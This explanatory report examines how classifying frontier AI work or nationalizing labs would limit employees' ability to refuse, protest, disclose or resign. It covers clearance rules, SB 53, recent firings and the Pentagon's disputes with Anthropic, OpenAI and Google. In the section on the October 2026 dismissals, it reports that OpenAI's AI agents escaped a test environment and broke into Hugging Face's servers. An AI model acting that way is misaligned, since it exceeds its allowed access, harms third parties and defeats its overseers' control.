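# How classifying frontier AI work would change lab employees' freedom to object

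## What is classified work, and how can AI lab employees object now?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are private-sector companies that train the most capable general AI models. Most of what their staff know about unreleased models is commercial property. That knowledge could become a state secret if a lab takes on classified contracts, or if the government imposes security rules on the lab or takes it over. An employee who objected to the work would then face different rules about whom to tell, and different penalties for telling the wrong person.

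Employees matter to the oversight of these companies because outsiders see so little of their work. The labs use their most advanced models internally before anyone else can, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) considered it likely that a growing number would never be released. If a model is never released, the staff who build and test it may be the only people who could warn of a problem.

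### How information becomes a state secret

US officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm that its release could do to national security. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, releasing Confidential information could cause damage, releasing Secret information could cause serious damage, and releasing Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. An official with classification authority must decide to classify the information, and anyone who copies or summarizes it afterward must carry its marking over to the new document. Nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, is an exception because US law treats it as secret from its creation, whoever produced it.

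A security clearance is a government finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person may see only the information at that level that their task requires. Some material is also held in compartments, which only people on a named access list can see. Intelligence material with extra access rules is called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and staff may work with it only in an approved room or building, called a SCIF. As a result, two engineers with the same clearance who sit next to each other may not be allowed to know what the other is building.

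Employees of private companies usually gain access to classified information through a government contract. The company obtains a facility clearance, the government's finding that it may handle classified information, and sponsors employees for their own clearances. Before seeing any of the information, each employee signs a nondisclosure agreement with the United States government, which the employer cannot waive. The information belongs to the government, and the agreement still binds employees after they leave the company. Classification also extends to what employees write using the information, so a complaint that draws on classified test results is itself classified. Employees who break the agreement risk prison as well as the firing and lawsuit that can follow a breach of a private confidentiality agreement.

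### Four ways of objecting

An employee who thinks the work is wrong or dangerous can refuse the task, protest inside the company, tell outsiders, or resign and give the reasons. People often combine these, and employees whose protests management ignores tend to try another option. How effective these options are depends on what the employee knows, whether there is anyone to tell, what protection they have against punishment, and whether they can afford to leave.

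Refusing a task depends most on knowing what the work is for. An engineer who makes a model faster cannot refuse to help with a weapon if nobody has mentioned the weapon. Employees who refuse also need legal protection, and US law provides little. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common state rule that bars employers from punishing someone who refuses to take part in breaking the law. Aviation workers have broader protection and may stop work that they reasonably believe violates aviation rules or standards. An AI researcher who considers a lawful training run reckless has no comparable right. If the manager insists, a researcher who still refuses needs savings or another job offer, and some also need a visa that does not depend on the job.

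Protest inside the company doesn't spread the secret, so it raises the fewest legal difficulties. It needs colleagues who know the same facts and someone senior who will listen without retaliating. OpenAI had a formal channel in 2024. When employees complained publicly that they could not raise concerns, the company pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But having a formal channel does not guarantee that employees are safe from reprisal. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi relays the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who sent the board a memo about weak protection against espionage and says the personnel department gave him an official warning for it. OpenAI later fired him. He says the main official reason was a leak, in a document he had shared with outside researchers, and that the memo was why he was fired instead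 of warned again.

An employee who tells outsiders needs evidence, a recipient who can both understand it and act on it, and strong protection, because the disclosure usually breaks a promise of confidentiality. An employee who resigns can no longer be fired, which is the employer's main sanction, but still needs money and the freedom to speak afterwards. A contract that silences former staff removes most of the force of a resignation, even if it leaves them free to go.

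### What private employees sign, and what the law gives back

Most private employment in the United States is at will, so either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Legal protections against dismissal have wide gaps. Wilson and colleagues count forty-four states that bar dismissals contrary to public policy, but courts have asked whistleblowers to point to a specific statute that the employer broke, and in mid-2025 no federal statute governed the development of dangerous AI. Federal securities law protects people who report fraud on investors. Wilson and colleagues urged Congress to pass a bill for AI whistleblowers that would go further.

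Employees are also bound by the agreements they sign and by trade secret law, which protects confidential business information that gives a company an edge. Training techniques clearly qualify as trade secrets, and safety procedures might. A finding that a model is dangerous may not, as Wilson and colleagues point out, so an employee could sometimes describe a hazard without revealing anything the law protects. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not protect people who disclose them to the press.

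British staff, including those at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, have somewhat stronger legal protection. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. It also protects disclosures to the media, under stricter conditions. It does not cover a disclosure that is itself a crime, so staff could lose this protection once official secrets law applies to the information.

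OpenAI's exit paperwork shows how far a private contract could go. Until 2024 the company asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from these terms. This promise seems to predate the June 2024 open letter that Wilson and colleagues credit for the change, since The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, a news report on the letter, describes the promise as already made.

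That letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full, had thirteen signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with their own employers, who might be the ones ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, because they cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. The signatories asked the labs to drop non-disparagement terms, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details. That is a fair criticism of the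 letter as evidence about OpenAI, but people who say their contracts bind them to silence can hardly be expected to give many. One signatory, Jacob Hilton, credited OpenAI with changing its policy but added that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

In July 2024 OpenAI employees filed a complaint under securities law. It alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up rewards that Congress had intended for whistleblowers. The complaint brought in AI safety by treating broken safety commitments as a deception of investors. Wilson and colleagues note that this theory fails for a company that had made no public commitments, since it would have deceived nobody, however dangerous its models. They also quote an anonymous survey of AI employees, in which one respondent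 had never heard of any government reporting channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. They give no figures to show how common this fear is.

### California's SB 53

California filled part of the gap in September 2025 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its whistleblower rules have two levels.

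Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" may report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, even if nobody has broken a law. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

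All other employees rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 makes that statute more useful by giving labs new legal duties, whose violation employees can report. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, and large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, counts these new grounds for reporting as the law's main success, since an engineer with no safety role can now report that a lab's public statements about its safeguards are false.

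The procedure favors the employee. Once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to those who use it, and show the reports to officers and directors each quarter. But LawAI lists many gaps in the law. Contractors have no protection, though labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. The law does not bar companies from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report. The state fine for retaliation is capped at $10,000, too little to deter a large developer, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a risk breaks no law. The term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress,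 and the law does not expressly protect disclosure to the public, even in an emergency. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes some of the law's narrowness to late amendments that reduced who was eligible.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes any lawful activity of the federal government, so an employee who feared a lawful military use of a model could not report it under that heading. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. On that wording, a contract that barred staff from discussing a secret project with California's attorney general would override their right to report it to that office. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53, while *California State Politics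 AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a Justice Department task force has made California's AI laws a target.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute goes back to July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was the company's technical contact.

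*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not describe them. It called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the handling of the dismissals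 had discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI.

Outsiders cannot settle this because neither side has published what the researchers shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the shared material concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company could have sound security reasons to guard that information.

The legal position is clearer than the facts. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who withheld judgment on the firings but said that California protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company. He knew of no law that protected sharing with a private safety group, and thought there probably should not be one. Wilson and colleagues want much stronger protection, but they also propose none for disclosures to outside parties other than the government. So even if the researchers'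 account is accurate, they may have had no whistleblower claim.

### Leaving and saying why

Resignation has lately been the most visible of the four. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and posted his resignation letter on X. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify at an October 5 hearing, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

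Coxon's case met the conditions unusually well. He knew the work firsthand, he could afford to leave, and his audience included lawmakers. Contracts still limit what former employees can reveal about a model or training method, but a general warning reveals no trade secrets, and they can post one the day they leave. Someone who has held certain clearances may first have to submit the text for government prepublication review.

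## Which proposals would bring frontier AI labs under state secrecy?

People use "nationalization" for almost any plan that gives the government a larger role in frontier AI, although strictly it means state ownership. For an employee who wants to object, secrecy matters more than ownership. The government could buy half of a lab's shares and leave the staff as free to speak as before, because shareholders do not own a company's research and a share purchase puts nobody under a secrecy agreement. It could also give a classified contract to an entirely private lab, and staff on that contract could go to prison for describing their work.

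The proposals range from public shareholdings, which would involve no classification, to a single project on a guarded site, where almost everything about the work would be secret. Plans to vet and monitor private labs' staff fall in between, as does an executive order that has already classified one kind of AI testing.

### Public ownership

On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay in shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans votes, board seats and dividends. Three days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately pitched a government stake to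 officials before Sanders announced his bill.

A shareholding of this kind does not make a company's work secret. The Cato Institute, a think tank, estimates that the administration already holds stakes in roughly twenty private companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Public directors might help an employee who objects, since the employee could complain to a board member outside management. But they could also vote to take on classified work even if staff objected.

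David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, attacked the Sanders bill, saying it would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". He feared a Chinese-style system of control over citizens, but his objection also applies to staff who want to report a lab. California's SB 53 lets some of them take a warning to a federal authority. If the federal government owned half the company, that authority would answer to a government that could lose money if the warning became public.

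Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, and Nathan E. Sanders want the government to take over the labs if investors desert them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they complain that the founders promised to serve humanity, but market incentives then led their companies to protect investor value. Their argument gives no reason for secrecy, but government ownership would make secrecy easier to impose. A lab's research would belong to the government from the day of the takeover, and officials could then classify it under the existing rules.

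### What the government already asks of labs

Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on the same day that Sanders announced his bill. The order gave agencies sixty days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as August 1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

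The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for the labs. A participating lab gives the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and helps officials choose those partners. An earlier draft would have asked for up to ninety days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The order does not authorize any mandatory license for developing or releasing a model. According to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, it also sets no criteria for choosing the partners, so officials have wide discretion over which outsiders see a covered model early.

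For staff, the secrecy in this arrangement is limited to the government's tests. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but only cleared employees can read a classified assessment. A cleared employee might then know how the NSA had rated the company's model and be unable to tell the colleagues who built it. The lab's own test results remain company property, and the order does not change what employees may do with them.

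The government's access is subject to "insider-risk" and "nondisclosure requirements", among others. The natural reading is that these protect the labs against leaks by officials, but the wording leaves unclear whom they bind, and a framework could apply them to lab staff who work with the agencies. Only the framework's terms would show whom they bind, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether participating labs have agreed to vet or silence any of their employees.

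The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. According to a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access to their advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches. The essay also says that the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, citing a way around its safeguards but giving no evidence or specifics. Anthropic was able to reply publicly that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, because its knowledge of its own model was not a state secret.

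### Clearances for the staff of private labs

The case for tighter rules on staff starts with the risk that someone will steal a model. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In 2024 RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US government, published a scale of five security levels for protecting weights. A lab at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and a lab at level 5 could withstand the most capable states. No company had reached level 3 when Belfield reviewed the scale in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a lab spending its own money could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two or three. Level 5 would take at least five years and the support of national security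 agencies, because it requires air-gapped facilities at secure locations and help in catching foreign spies.

RAND's levels are security standards, and a lab could meet most of them without holding any classified information. They would still limit what employees know, because one of RAND's priorities is to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems. That would leave fewer people who might notice something wrong.

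Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than twenty leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked government-style vetting of lab staff tenth for cost-effectiveness among possible security measures. Gekker's team describes two ways to do it. Labs could obtain facility clearances and put staff through the ordinary clearance process, or they could run their own "clearance-like" systems, with tiers of access and selected government checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, but no formal clearance. A full government investigation covers a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment, past jobs and social media, and may include a polygraph. The team also wants labs to repeat the checks periodically and enforce need-to-know rules with technical controls.

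A government clearance would restrict employees' speech much more than a lab's private imitation of one, because only the real clearance brings the government's secrecy agreement and its criminal penalties. Under a private system, staff are still bound by their ordinary contracts and trade secret law, and statutes such as SB 53 still apply. Both systems have much the same effect on employees' ability to refuse a task, since either can keep an engineer from learning what the work is for.

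Repeated vetting could also catch objectors. Gekker and colleagues want labs to watch for "behavior that could indicate compromise", and a security officer might interpret an employee's unexplained contact with a journalist or an outside evaluator that way. Contact with an evaluator was already part of the reason for OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, with no clearance system involved. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules would slow research and put off talented people. They also disclose that Irregular, which employs some of them and sells security testing to frontier labs, could profit from several of the paper's recommendations, though staff vetting is not one of the examples they give.

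### Locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, would go much further. In Situational Awareness, an essay series published that June, he proposes that all research staff work from a SCIF (a secure facility for classified information), with security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". The data centers would be air-gapped and as well guarded as the most secure military bases. He thinks private companies cannot do this alone, partly because only the government can "threaten imprisonment for leaking secrets".

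He expects artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, to decide military competition between states. He argues that the training methods that lead to it could help China as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, and that an expert could explain one in a short conversation. By his account, thousands of people at the labs knew the most important secrets in 2024, with almost no background checks. He believes that only dozens need the details of any one breakthrough, so a lab could vet, separate and closely watch that group. He argues that no lab will accept the delay from such measures on its own while its rivals race ahead, so he concludes that the government must impose them on every lab.

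He supports this with a story from the atomic bomb. In 1940 Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, which might slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. Fermi reluctantly agreed. German physicists had made a faulty measurement of graphite and, with nothing to check it against, turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their project. The story is good evidence that secrecy can work, but weaker evidence for clearances and prison terms, since Fermi kept quiet because a colleague persuaded him.

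Aschenbrenner's dismissal shows how his proposed rules would affect someone in his position. If the document he shared with outside researchers had contained classified information, sharing it could have been a crime. The rules would also have restricted his memo to the board about weak security, because he could lawfully have sent classified details only to directors with the right clearance and a need to know.

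Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, reached similar conclusions after a year of work and more than a hundred interviews with specialists. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the government might back a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Harrises want investigators to ask where an employee's relatives live and to cross-check travel histories. Security staff would monitor employees' communications and could review their personal phones and laptops. Research would move to new sites far from cities, where foreign agents would find it harder to eavesdrop. The Harrises admit that such measures invade privacy and frustrate researchers, but suspect that many of the best researchers would come anyway because they see the work as a calling.

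Their proposal with the most serious consequences for anyone who objects is an executive order letting labs hire and fire on the basis of the new background checks, expressly to avoid lawsuits for wrongful termination. That would weaken SB 53, which relies mainly on such lawsuits to deter retaliation. A company could defend itself by pointing to a failed check, and an employee could hardly contest it if the evidence were secret.

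"AI 2027", a fictional forecast that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes vetting used this way. As the government tightens security at an invented lab, some employees lose their positions because others fear they will become whistleblowers. The scenario isn't based on a real case, but the lab would need little more than the power to screen staff and dismiss those who fail, which Harris and Harris recommend.

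Harris and Harris want officials to have trusted channels to technical researchers, including whistleblowers, that bypass lab executives. They did not intend their proposal to silence staff. They want these channels because of what they heard from lab insiders, who provided much of their evidence. Some insiders had seen executives shut down calls for better security, and a former researcher said labs were trying to crack down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government. Another researcher took Jeremie Harris aside during a lab tour and asked him to recommend nationalization. These witnesses are anonymous and the published text is heavily redacted, so readers cannot check how widespread the problem is. If the accounts are right, some employees worried about lax security or an unsafe model would find the government more willing to listen than their own managers. This would help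 much less if the complaint was about the government's own use of the model.

### A single central project

Other proposals would gather the leading work into one program. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission asked for multiyear contracting authority and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for supplies. It set no terms for staff, so only the comparison with the wartime bomb project implies secrecy. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, saw broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little intention to regulate AI companies. In that climate, labs could sign contracts with secrecy terms well before Congress passes any law to protect their employees.

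In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in his series, Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thinks this could happen without literal nationalization. The labs might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that works with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location and work under the restrictions he proposed for the labs. These researchers could lose nearly all their freedom to discuss the work, even if a private company still employed them.

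He defends the plan as a check on power. He argues that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in the world, and that the state has courts, elected bodies and generals who refuse illegal orders. He says the labs' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also wants Congress involved, noting that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project.

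The insiders whose refusal carries weight in this argument are soldiers. Officers have a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order, but researchers working for a contractor have no equivalent duty and, under present law, little protection if they refuse. Aschenbrenner treats unvetted lab employees mainly as a danger, because one of them might go rogue unnoticed. He adds that a chief executive who tried to seize power with superintelligence might not need the staff's cooperation, since AI would be doing most of their work by then. If so, the officials running a central project would not need it either.

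Belfield proposes a project shared between the United States and its allies. It would begin with a pilot, grow in stages and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Frontier training runs would take place at facilities under extensive security controls. He argues that a joint project could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by large technology companies or a single state. His steps for regulating companies at home include stricter security for staff, and he expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies at RAND's two highest security levels.

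An allied project would also bring British staff under state secrecy. Aschenbrenner wants Britain in the coalition because of Google DeepMind, and his model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear research. If official secrets law covered DeepMind's work on the project, its London employees could lose their whistleblower protection.

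In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a government-centralized AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. The technical teams would be the first to know of a new risk, so she proposes requiring them to report dangerous capabilities and giving them a channel for dissent, backed by whistleblower protections. Reports would go to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors, and would stay inside the government.

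Hastings-Woodhouse also describes how the government could centralize frontier AI development without buying any companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies accept national defense contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. A government project that took most of the available computing power could leave private labs unable to train frontier models. She notes that experts dispute whether this would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

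### Soft nationalization

Aschenbrenner's political forecast has not come true so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's predictions with the record up to May 21, 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for a central project. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

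*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes his reasoning on the grounds that AGI may be a general input to thousands of products, each combining it with different tools and data, rather than one all-powerful machine that governments would fight to keep from everyone else. In that case, the government could keep its military uses secret without controlling the companies that supply the AI. On this view, only the people who work on those uses would need clearances, and most lab employees would keep the freedoms they have now.

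Soft nationalization, in which government control of private labs grows through contracts, rules and security demands, falls between the two. According to The Cairo Review, it is already under way. In the essay's likely sequence, the government first demands information through reporting rules, model tests and security requirements. It then makes some training runs and releases conditional on its agreement. Next, it brings the labs into its own operations, with classified development work and secure facilities for selected models. A forced takeover becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis occurs, because it would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly. The expected result resembles the defense industry, with "private ownership, public dependence, classified interfaces, security clearances".

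The idea of partial nationalization is so loose that almost any regulation can look like a step toward state control. Many hazardous industries report incidents to a regulator and are not considered partly nationalized, and employees of a lab that files such reports can still speak as freely as before. Their position changes when classified development begins, late in the sequence. The essay predicts pressure for classified development if the military comes to depend on frontier models for cyber operations or targeting, because it would then want assured access and the power to override a lab's refusal.

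If control grows this way, secrecy would probably spread through the staff one team at a time. An employee who would never join a Manhattan Project might not be asked to, and might only see some colleagues move to work they could no longer discuss. This also weakens the claim that a takeover would fail because researchers would quit, since no single step would give all of them a reason to leave at once.

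A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which an essay in The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. Employee protest could also make tighter control more likely. According to the essay, if a leading lab refuses certain uses, or its staff revolt against defense work, policymakers can be expected to look for other ways to get what they want, including purchasing power, export controls and security classification.

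## What happened when lab employees opposed classified contracts?

Google employees have twice organized against their company's work for the Pentagon. In 2018 management gave way and let a contract lapse. In 2026 it signed an agreement for classified work the same day hundreds of employees asked it to refuse. Both times, staff could read about the contracts in the press, argue over them with colleagues and sign letters. They would be less able to do these things if their own research were secret.

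### Project Maven and the air gap

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Most Google staff outside the cloud division did not learn of the company's Maven contract until February 2018, five months after Google signed it, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). More than 4,000 people, about 5 percent of full-time staff, signed a petition against it. At least twelve resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and let the contract expire in March 2019.

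Employees campaigning against the contract learned about it through internal message boards and leaks. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but later reports said Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. In an internal email that Bloomberg News also saw, Greene admitted that she had put off correcting the figure because the correction would leak.

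Earlier in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates a customer's computers from the rest of a network. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, and Amazon and Microsoft were ahead of it. Accounts differ on what the engineers achieved. One person told Bloomberg News that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the feature, while another said the group had got it scaled back. It was unclear whether Google had dropped the idea, and other engineers could easily have done the work. The refusal seems to have mattered more as an example, since current and former employees called it a catalyst for the wider protests.

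The nine engineers knew what the feature was for and could tell colleagues why they objected. Compartments on a secret project could prevent engineers from knowing what their work is for or explaining their objections to colleagues.

Even in 2018, employees' opposition had more effect on Google than on the Pentagon. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Google's part of Maven, and the program continued.

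### Anthropic's refusal

The firmest refusal of 2026 came from Anthropic's management, so the company's employees did not have to refuse anything themselves. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused its request to relax both limits.

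President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on February 27 and March 3 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and ordering every federal agency to stop using its products. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

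Hegseth had invoked two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it won in only one. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation, based on an "empty invocation of national security". On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. He rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

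The judges disagreed mainly about intent. The statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product that the government relies on. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors. The majority held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deceptive sabotage. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, agrees with her and warns of uncertainty for any firm selling to the military.

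The ruling makes it riskier for management to side with employees who want limits, because the government can now exclude a supplier that insists on such limits. It does not apply to an individual employee who declines a task.

By September 10, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and Under Secretary Emil Michael expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. If the Pentagon keeps several suppliers, a future refusal by one lab will disrupt its work less.

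### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes extracts that allow the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes". It also lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

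The published contract wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that other features of the deal close this gap. The models run only in the cloud, and the company believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls that limit what the models do, and can cancel the contract if the government breaks it.

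*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the deal provoked dissent inside OpenAI and a customer boycott, and that at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologized for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". On March 2 OpenAI announced new language barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Employees were not the only source of pressure, because customers were leaving too. But both groups could read some of the contract's wording and object to it, which would have been impossible if the terms had been secret.

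Google's agreement, signed on April 27, gives the company less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites reporting by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The reported text says the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. It also says Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government operational decisions, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Experts told Nolan that the "should not" clause does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He found no such requirement in OpenAI's published extracts, but warned that unpublished parts of that contract might undermine its assurances.

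### The cleared staff in the loop

OpenAI's agreement uses the company's own employees as a safeguard. Cleared engineers will help the government use the models, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. It reports that, under an amendment dated February 27, OpenAI will embed engineers within the military and may send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

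OpenAI has not explained what "in the loop" means, and the government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the researchers can block a use or only advise against it. Under ordinary need-to-know rules, an engineer who sets up the system for one command would probably see the tasks officers give it and some of the answers. A safety researcher might see requests that a filter flagged. Neither would automatically learn how another command used the same model, or what officers did with an answer.

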